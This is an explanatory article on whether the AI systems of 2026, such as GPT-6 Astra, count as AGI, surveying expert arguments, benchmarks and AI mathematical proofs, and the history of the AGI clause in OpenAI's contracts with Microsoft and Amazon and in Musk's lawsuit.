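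The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets more detailed criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, which is much harder than fooling a judge for five minutes. The judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio, according to a copy of the question on another forecasting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must also do well on set tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a detailed model car when connected to suitable robotic hardware. The model car requirement could delay a positive answer for years even if AI could do all office work, and several of the definitions above would not include it.

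In early 2025 the median forecast for this question was April 2030. By March 2026 it had moved to September 2032, according to a copy of the question kept by Longterm Wiki. Astra has been released since then, so the forecast may have changed again.

Detailed criteria do not guarantee that people will accept the verdict. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that a system could meet all the Metaculus criteria and still not be AGI at 76%. The market's creator will settle it by deciding whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI.

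## Do the systems of 2026 count as AGI?

Among people who have seen the same results from the AI systems of 2026, some think AGI is already here, some think it is not here yet, and others think the question has no stable meaning. GPT-6 Astra brought the dispute into the news in September. Since then, AI systems have proved several famous mathematical results, which weakens some of the arguments and doesn't affect others.

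### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He made no formal declaration, and OpenAI's launch post didn't claim AGI. The post mostly listed test results and examples of work.

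Before the launch, Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He recalled that OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would agree on, and said that it "hasn't played out like that at all". He expected AI to cross "most people's AGI threshold" with either the previous model, Astra or the next one. This is mainly a prediction that most people will come to accept that AGI exists, which they could do while still disagreeing about what it is.

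Jensen Huang was blunter, writing "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September as he congratulated OpenAI on Astra. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, the site of OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Huang had sold the chips and Crusoe had built the data centre.

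Huang's September post was his third such announcement, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, adding that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. Roytburg attributes the billion-dollar standard to Huang, but Fortune's report from March (2026) shows that Fridman proposed it. R&D World reports that Huang also conceded that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were 0%. So in March he was using "AGI" for something well short of the ability to do his and his employees' work. His September post did not mention the billion-dollar company or any other standard.

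Information Age reports that Sam Altman recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. When the host asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, Altman said it wouldn't matter. He said people at OpenAI talk more about a continuous rise towards superintelligence than about whether they have reached AGI.

AGI Society found that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or test. The Next Web reported instead that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gave as "systems generally smarter than humans". AGI Society's account is better supported, because that isn't the charter's definition and Brockman said in the Stratechery interview that people have their own definitions.

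AGI Society also compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing and found that nobody had tried Astra on several of them. One was the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The only relevant evidence came from earlier GPT models.

### Which results belong to Astra

Five days after the launch, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that carries a $1 million award. The proof shows that the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can "blow up", or develop a singularity, in finite time. People who thought AGI had arrived could easily see this as confirmation.

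But the proof came from OpenAI's stronger internal model, not from Astra. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents running on that model found it under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Someone who gave Astra the original problem would have no good reason to expect a solution, even with 10,000 copies. The proof is strong evidence of what AI could do inside OpenAI in September, and it could support a claim that AGI existed there. It is much weaker support for Huang's claim, which was about Astra.

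Astra does have mathematical results of its own. For more than a decade, the best known result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that limit to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it further, to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps that nobody had improved for more than 80 years.

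The same rule applies to failures. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI. He described asking a model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, which it did, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The model was GPT-5.6, so his experience shows little about Astra.

OpenAI's own figures also make it hard to single out Astra as the point at which AGI arrived:

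| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | not given | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Astra improved greatly on some tests, but on the last of these measures, an overall index, it scored only 0.3 points above its predecessor and 4.5 points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its overall performance should probably say the same of Fable 5.1. These figures fit Huang's announcement less well than Brockman's remark that the decisive model could be Astra, its predecessor or its successor.

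### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas explained to Musser in September 2026 why he and Peter Norvig already considered language models AGI in 2023. A language model trains on one narrow task, predicting the next word, but doing that well requires a lot of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. People can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, but he sees no clear separation between language and reasoning in a language model. Users can therefore ask a language model for almost anything.

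This is a good argument that language models are general in the sense of breadth. It doesn't establish how well they do these things, and the models of 2023 did many of them badly.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, because they set a standard of performance. The four researchers, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then reject several common demands. A general intelligence need not be perfect or know everything, they argue, because no person meets those standards. It also need not work like a human brain or surpass people.

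They judge systems by behaviour, as we judge one another. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check that she understands her work. Since no single test is decisive, Chen and colleagues describe three levels of increasingly demanding evidence, which Erika Johnson summarises for their university:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
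- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

They concluded that the best models had already reached the first two levels. Most people never reach the second level, yet we consider them generally intelligent, so it would be a double standard to deny that a machine with better results is generally intelligent too.

Chen and colleagues also answer objections by analogy. They argue that models can be intelligent even though they make things up, because people have false memories too and state them confidently. Waiting for instructions doesn't rule out intelligence either, since we would call an oracle intelligent if it answered every question correctly but spoke only when asked. Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to become one is just as good as a master who took one year. They answer the objection that models have no body by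 pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

### Can we judge a machine as we judge a person?

In the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the inference from behaviour to intelligence. An enormous table that stored a suitable reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, but only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent. Maudlin concludes that we should consider everything we know about a system, including how it came to exist. For example, a glance is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit in a shop grew on a plant, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

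The table is a poor analogy for current AI, because nobody at OpenAI had written down a solution to Navier–Stokes for the agents to look up. But Maudlin's broader point matters a great deal for the expert level of evidence. Human abilities tend to go together, so we can safely assume that a person who has won an olympiad medal could also move a playlist between two music services. We can't assume this about a model, because models can be brilliant at one task and poor at an easier one. The same medal is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person. Chen and colleagues need to show that models can do almost all human cognitive tasks, and a list of the most impressive ones can't establish that.

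Other replies in the same discussion identify smaller problems. Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. This is inconsistent, but they could fix it by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. Will Conner thinks general intelligence may require a system to form new goals when its situation changes. The oracle example doesn't rebut this, because it may show only that something can be intelligent, not generally intelligent, without goals of its own.

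In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we should not infer intelligence from a language model's behaviour, because statistical text prediction is already a sufficient explanation for it. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that text prediction could not fully explain.

That standard seems impossible to meet, because a machine's mechanism always produces its behaviour, however clever. If scientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons, we wouldn't decide that people had never been intelligent. We also can't tell which problems a model can solve just from knowing that it predicts text. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers behind the *Nature* comment, says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

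### The case that AGI is not here yet

Most people who think AGI has not arrived accept that current models are very capable, but they doubt that the models are reliable, keep learning, learn efficiently or have original ideas.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of another published reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus focus on reliability. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the material they received signalled uncertainty. An employer who checked only the final ratings could miss this difference, which would matter most in unfamiliar or ambiguous cases.

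Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse others of weakening the term. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, and that people later redefined it as success on benchmarks or as paid work. But Gubrud's original use of the phrase was about machines doing people's work, so a definition based on work is at least as old as theirs.

Gary Marcus, one of the three, objected within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the research firm Forrester. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult but now relies on the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which look more like superintelligence. The ten tasks are a much harder standard, although Roytburg presents them as things a well-educated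 adult can do. But Marcus published the list in December 2024, so he did not invent it to exclude Astra. He did not dismiss the model either, and wrote in an early reaction that several reports suggested a "genuine advance", as gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI* on a physics forum.

Toby Walsh's prediction that Astra will fail at things an eight-year-old can do is also about reliability. He told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra did so well, measures only part of AGI, and that probably no single test will ever be enough because AGI is meant to be general. His prediction is easy to check, and such a failure would be good evidence that Astra falls short of any definition that requires it to match all human cognitive abilities. It would be weaker evidence under Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires almost all of them.

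Joscha Bach complains that today's systems are inefficient. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. Humans don't meet that standard either, so it can't be a test of human-level AI. A more modest version, that a system should learn from about as little experience as a person does, is close to Chollet's definition. Chen and colleagues' example of the slow chess master doesn't refute this version, because it is about skill, which Chollet distinguishes from intelligence.

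Brockman's interviewer suggested that AGI might require continual learning, which means improving from experience after training has ended. Agents currently manage without it largely by writing notes and reading them later. Brockman thinks the important thing is whether a system adapts to its user, and he regards it as a detail whether memories are stored in the model itself or in a "scratchpad". Models have achieved more with notes than he expected.

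He may be right about facts and instructions, which are easy to write down. Skill is harder to write down, because people who get better at a job often can't explain what they now do differently. A fair test would be to give an agent six months of work in one company and see whether it improved as much as a good new employee; if it did, it would hardly matter where it stored its memories.

Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it is faster than he is but does nothing he could not do himself. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. This is one person's experience with one model, but Goertzel helped popularise the term AGI and is not hostile to the idea.

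Halperin draws a different kind of evidence from interest rates. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin thinks this is partly because of spending on data centres. But he told Roytburg that Astra added little to the rise. He also cited the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. This suggests that investors do not expect an economic transformation soon. It is weak evidence about what the models can do, because investors may be wrong and companies may take years to use a new ability.

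### What the autumn's proofs change

The mathematical results of October to December 2026 weaken the objection about originality most. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had played down earlier AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they argued that the models had mainly searched and recombined existing techniques quickly, and that some of the problems had remained open only because few people had worked on them.

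That explanation doesn't fit the newer results well. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. On 2 December Anthropic posted a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument.

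Goertzel was describing Astra, and unreleased models produced these proofs, so the proofs don't refute him. But they make it hard to believe that AI of this general kind cannot have original ideas. Some doubt remains about individual cases, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, which led to a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

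Before these results, Marcus had also complained on X that nobody knew how many mathematical problems the models had tried and failed to solve, and that there was no evidence that success on easily checked problems carries over to everything else. His first complaint is now much weaker. OpenAI's October release included solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Solving or making progress on about 9% of them is extraordinary for open research problems, though the model made no reported progress on the rest.

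His second complaint still stands. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works, but nobody can check a business plan or a diagnosis this way. The weaker results described earlier suggest that success in mathematics has not yet carried over to real work.

The proofs are also evidence of how much help the models need. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models depend on people to set tasks, judge results and correct mistakes. Mathematicians did direct the Navier–Stokes agents. But *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic's paper refuting a long-standing assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, reports that the company's model found the core algorithm with no human input. Models evidently need less guidance during the work than critics thought. People still chose the problems, however,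 so the proofs do not answer Conner's objection that models don't form their own goals.

The results have little bearing on efficiency or continual learning. Using 10,000 agents on one problem is, if anything, an example of the inefficiency Bach dislikes. A model can also find a brilliant proof without getting any better at its next task.

Chen and colleagues' argument did not depend on the proofs, because they had described revolutionary breakthroughs as superhuman evidence, beyond what we ask of people. AI has now arguably produced such evidence in mathematics, which makes it even stranger to deny that the best systems are intelligent. But the proofs come from the field where models were already strongest, so they add little to the case that this intelligence is *general*.

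### Does the question have a stable standard?

Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", a view that more proofs would not change. A high score shows that a system does well on that test, but no score can show that it has entered a different category of intelligence if nobody has defined that category.

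She criticises both of OpenAI's definitions. What counts as "economically valuable work" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and this standard gives care or ethical judgement less weight than productivity. "Generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools.

Johnson also says that Astra has not achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to reject Huang's announcement as unsupported, but it leaves her own claim no better supported.

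*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, is more consistent. It objects that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI. It argues that the deeper problem is their question, because intelligence consists of many related abilities and the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another.

People can still choose one definition of AGI and ask whether current systems meet it. If general intelligence means understanding and attempting almost any intellectual task, often at expert level, the best systems of 2026 probably have it. If it means outperforming people at most paid work with little supervision, as OpenAI's charter requires, the evidence from real work counts against them. Judging them by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult would require a score for Astra or one of its successors, which Hendrycks and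 colleagues have not published.

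## What happened when a contract depended on AGI?

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor. The contract gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology that would shrink or end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies rewrote this AGI clause more than once but never used it, and they appear to have dropped it in April 2026.

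| Version | Who could declare AGI | What could stop a false declaration | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | A lawsuit | Any rights to AGI itself |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board | A profit test of about $100 billion, or a lawsuit | Access to AGI and later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | An independent expert panel | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights, and access to research methods |
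| April 2026 | Nobody needs to | Not applicable | Nothing, under the published terms |

### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in it and become its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI needed a lot of computing power and thought that building a product to pay for it would change the company's focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

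Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. So the AGI limit was at first a second safeguard, in addition to OpenAI's general right to refuse. It became more important in September 2020, when OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3.

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) quotes OpenAI's website as stating that AGI "is excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" and that OpenAI's board "determines when we've attained AGI". This was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and OpenAI's charter put its duty to humanity first.

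The arrangement let Microsoft profit from the work that led up to AGI while the nonprofit kept control of AGI itself. On paper, the board could take a system away from Microsoft by classifying it as AGI, and Microsoft had no vote. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers, and the board would have put both at risk by declaring AGI. Musk alleges that by November 2023 Microsoft had paid only a fraction of a $10 billion commitment and could have crippled OpenAI by withholding its cloud service.

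The board would also have had to choose a definition. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of paid work, but the 2019 announcement described a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human, as if it combined the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system that ran most offices better than people do, without being a great scientist or composer, might meet the charter's definition but not the announcement's description. No outside body certified AGI, so Microsoft could have disputed any decision by citing the description the board had not used.

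### A profit test

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The 2023 agreement included a much more concrete test of AGI, which became known as "sufficient AGI". The public learned of it in December 2024, when the technology news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to a summary of that report quoted in software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profit that its first backers, including Microsoft, could ever claim, which was about $100 billion.

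There was a maximum because OpenAI had capped its investors' profits. Fortune reported that the cap for its first backers, set in 2019, was 100 times their investment. The 2023 test therefore makes sense as a rule about repayment. Once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay the early investors all they were owed, those investors would have much less reason to complain about losing their rights.

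The test protected Microsoft, presumably in return for the $10 billion it invested that year. OpenAI's board could no longer end Microsoft's rights just because a new model seemed very capable. But the board still had a reason to declare AGI, because a successful declaration would let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology to itself.

The $100 billion test was less precise than it sounds because it required only the *ability* to generate that much profit, which someone would have had to forecast. The reported wording also gives no deadline. If profits over 20 years counted, OpenAI could have met the test with a successful but fairly ordinary product that earned $5 billion a year. Profits also depend on competition. A model might earn $100 billion if nobody else had anything like it, but far less if Google and Anthropic sold equally good models cheaply, so whether OpenAI had achieved AGI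 under this test would have depended partly on its rivals' prices.

OpenAI also had its own scale for measuring progress, which became public in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared its five levels to those used for self-driving cars. Level 4 was AI that helps with inventions, and another level was AI that does the "work of an organization". Fortune (2024) could not tell which level would count as AGI, or whether AGI might need a sixth.

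This vagueness was convenient for a company with an AGI clause. If OpenAI had marked one level of the scale as AGI, Microsoft could have cited it in a contract dispute to argue that OpenAI had not reached AGI, and a critic such as Musk could have cited it to argue that OpenAI had. OpenAI may have had a more innocent reason not to mark a level, since researchers, as Fortune noted, also disagree about what intelligence is.

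### The clause as a bargaining tool

In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm so that it could eventually sell shares to the public. Microsoft withheld approval because it wanted OpenAI to give up the AGI clause first, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which relies on a report by The Information.

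The contract reportedly also barred Microsoft from building its own AGI until 2030. If that ban had stayed in force after a declaration of AGI, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's AGI and been barred from building a replacement. Futurism describes the AGI clause as ending the whole partnership, so Microsoft would also lose OpenAI's future products.

According to a Wall Street Journal report that OODA Loop summarised, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. In a February podcast that The Decoder quotes, he had also dismissed the idea of companies awarding themselves AGI milestones.

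Altman's optimism about AGI and Nadella's doubts each suited their own companies, because OpenAI had a stronger bargaining position if AGI seemed near and Microsoft's rights were worth more if it seemed far away. This is weak evidence that either man was insincere. Altman ran a company that existed to build AGI, and he would probably have been optimistic even without the clause. Nadella's doubts were also fairly common among people with no stake in the contract.

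Microsoft had reason to fight over the clause even if Nadella was right to doubt that AGI was within reach. The clause took effect at AGI, and OpenAI could *declare* AGI whether or not it had built it. Windows Central reports that Microsoft was worried about this. Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for acting in bad faith, but the case might have dragged on, perhaps while newer models came out.

OpenAI also had good reasons not to declare AGI. A declaration would probably have ended any chance of Microsoft approving the restructuring, and OpenAI might have had to persuade a judge that its systems could generate $100 billion in profit. The possibility of a declaration was therefore probably more useful to OpenAI than an actual one, because OpenAI could raise the possibility in every negotiation but could declare AGI only once, and might then lose in court.

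Altman said in August that AGI was "not a super useful term", which The Decoder finds ironic given how much money depended on it. But a term can be too vague for engineers and still have legal force because it is in a contract. The contract is more ironic than Altman's remark, since it made billions of dollars depend on a term that neither chief executive thought meant much.

### The expert panel

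After almost a year of negotiations, the companies reached a deal on 28 October 2025. Microsoft supported the restructuring and afterward held about 27% of the new for-profit company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration.

Microsoft would have lost three things at or after AGI:

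- **Exclusivity.** Until AGI, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Its cloud service, Azure, was also the only one that could offer the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.
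- **Research methods.** Microsoft could use the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Under the new terms, Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This nearly reversed the 2019 arrangement, which had excluded AGI from what Microsoft could use. Fortune (2025) judged that Microsoft had apparently won significant concessions, which seems right. From then on, the clause mostly governed money and exclusivity, and it no longer did much to keep AGI under the nonprofit's control.

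OpenAI still had a lot to gain from a verified declaration. If its revenue were $50 billion in a year, Microsoft's 20% share would be $10 billion. But Microsoft now owned about 27% of OpenAI, so for every dollar OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft's stake would gain about 27 cents in value and its net loss would be about 73 cents (ignoring tax and share price changes). Their interests still conflicted, though somewhat less than before.

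The panel was an improvement on letting one side decide. It is hard to know how well it would have worked, because the companies did not announce who would sit on it or what criteria it would use. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticizes this omission. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it. AI experts can reach opposite verdicts, as they did about Astra, so the choice of members and instructions could have decided the outcome.

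Under the published terms, the process also began only when OpenAI declared AGI. The panel could reject a false claim, but nobody could ask it to examine a system that OpenAI chose not to declare. Microsoft would have had little reason to ask, since it would lose money if the panel confirmed AGI, but the public had more reason to want to know.

OpenAI's summary also ties terms to three different events. Exclusivity lasted until AGI, while the revenue share lasted until the panel *verified* AGI. Microsoft was now free to build AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was *declared*, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. These limits were much higher than the amounts used to train the leading models of the time. The three events could have been months apart, especially if the panel worked slowly or rejected the first claim. The full contract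 may well have dealt with this, but the companies have not published it.

The limits on computing power were the easiest part to apply, because engineers can count calculations without agreeing on what intelligence is. But the limits would have ended with a declaration of AGI, so the companies still had to settle what qualified.

Around the same time, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced a different goal, to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" then, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The Decoder objects that this lets Altman choose whatever performance goal he likes. The objection is fair, because a company that waits until the deadline to define its target can choose a definition it has already met. This does little harm in a research goal, but a contract written the same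 way would not protect the other party.

### How the clause disappeared

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment from Nvidia, SoftBank and Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. In a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. OpenAI could therefore still declare that it had achieved AGI, the panel could still reject the claim, and both companies had the same amounts at stake as in October.

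In the statement, the two companies said the definition of AGI had not changed, but they did not disclose the definition, which the public had never seen. Outsiders knew about the $100 billion test from a leak about the 2023 agreement, but they could not tell whether the panel would apply that test, the one in the charter, or a new one.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. It would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

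The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied. They are probably right, because AGI cannot end a payment that continues whatever happens to the technology. Brockman also later told a reporter that the term no longer affected the agreement.

Microsoft gave up exclusivity and accepted a limit on OpenAI's payments to it. In return, OpenAI could no longer end those payments early by declaring AGI. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue from the relationship, according to court testimony that Quartz reported in May. Nadella testified that the investment was risky and could just as easily have returned nothing, GeekWire reported.

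OpenAI lost the chance to stop paying once it had built AGI, but it gained customers on other clouds and a limit on what it would owe. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue. Both companies could now calculate the payments from revenue figures and dates, which accountants can check, without having to agree on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

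When Brockman called Astra the start of an AGI era in September, his remark could no longer affect the payments. It probably would not have ended them under the October 2025 terms either, because he made no formal declaration and no panel had verified the claim. But under those terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have noticed OpenAI's president saying he personally thought AGI was here. The end of the clause may have let OpenAI's leaders speak more freely, but they also had a much better model to talk about, and the timing alone does not show which mattered more.

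### Amazon's hidden milestone

Amazon's part of the February investment raised a similar question. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, but only $15 billion was due by the end of March. The other $35 billion depended on later events, according to GeekWire's report on Amazon's filings with the US securities regulator.

Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, and would have to buy them if OpenAI moved to sell its shares on the stock market or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. After a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon would have five business days to pay. The public version of the filing omits the definition of that event. The obligation ends on 31 December 2028 if neither event has happened by then, and it also ends if the two companies' separate collaboration agreement is terminated.

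Several news outlets, including The Verge, speculated that the hidden milestone was AGI. Altman seemed to deny it when he told the broadcaster CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause.

Altman's words do not quite rule out an AGI milestone in the Amazon deal. They cover only a deal that stops at AGI, like the Microsoft agreement, under which Microsoft's rights would end. A milestone in the Amazon deal would instead trigger a payment. Altman may well have meant to deny both kinds of term, since people seldom choose their words so carefully in a television interview.

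The public record does not show what the milestone was. It could have been AGI, a revenue target, a technical goal for the companies' joint products, or something else. The secrecy is weak evidence of what it was, because Amazon also left out other terms, including what would count as a serious breach of the deal.

If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to claim it, because a successful claim would have brought in $35 billion within about a week. Amazon's interests would have been less simple than Microsoft's, because Amazon would have received shares for its money. It would have bought the shares willingly if they were worth more than the agreed price, so it would have had a reason to dispute the claim only if they were worth less.

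The hidden milestone may matter less if OpenAI goes public. If it did so before the end of 2028 and the deal was still in force, Amazon would have to invest the rest of the money even if the milestone had not been reached. By May, OpenAI was moving towards what could be one of the largest share sales in history, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### Musk asks a court to decide

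In February 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California court, accusing them of breaking a founding agreement to develop AGI as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. He also asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and was therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

This left Musk, a critic of OpenAI who had launched a competitor, xAI, the year before, arguing that OpenAI had achieved its main goal of building AGI. OpenAI had good reason to reply that its best model fell short. According to Musk's later complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), OpenAI and the other defendants denied that GPT-4 and its successors were AGI.

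Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam and in the 99th on the verbal section of a test for graduate school, and had scored 77% on an exam for wine experts. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

That evidence falls well short of the charter's definition, which Musk quoted. An exam covers a small part of a lawyer's job, and GPT-4 was not "highly autonomous". Musk claimed that it beat humans at "a wide variety" of valuable tasks, but the charter requires *most* valuable work. The researchers' phrase hurts his case as much as it helps, since an incomplete version of AGI is arguably not AGI. GPT-4 later scored 27% on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues designed to measure AGI.

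Musk also asked the court to rule on whether Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project, was AGI, although he admitted in his complaint that "it is not clear what Q* is". A judge could hardly have decided this when neither the court nor Musk knew what the system did.

Musk acknowledged that OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had attained AGI, but he wanted a court to decide because he believed the board could no longer judge fairly. The board had fired Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of the directors were gone. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had hand-picked replacements who knew little about AI, and that Microsoft had gained an observer's seat. He argued that the new board would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI, because Microsoft would then lose its licence.

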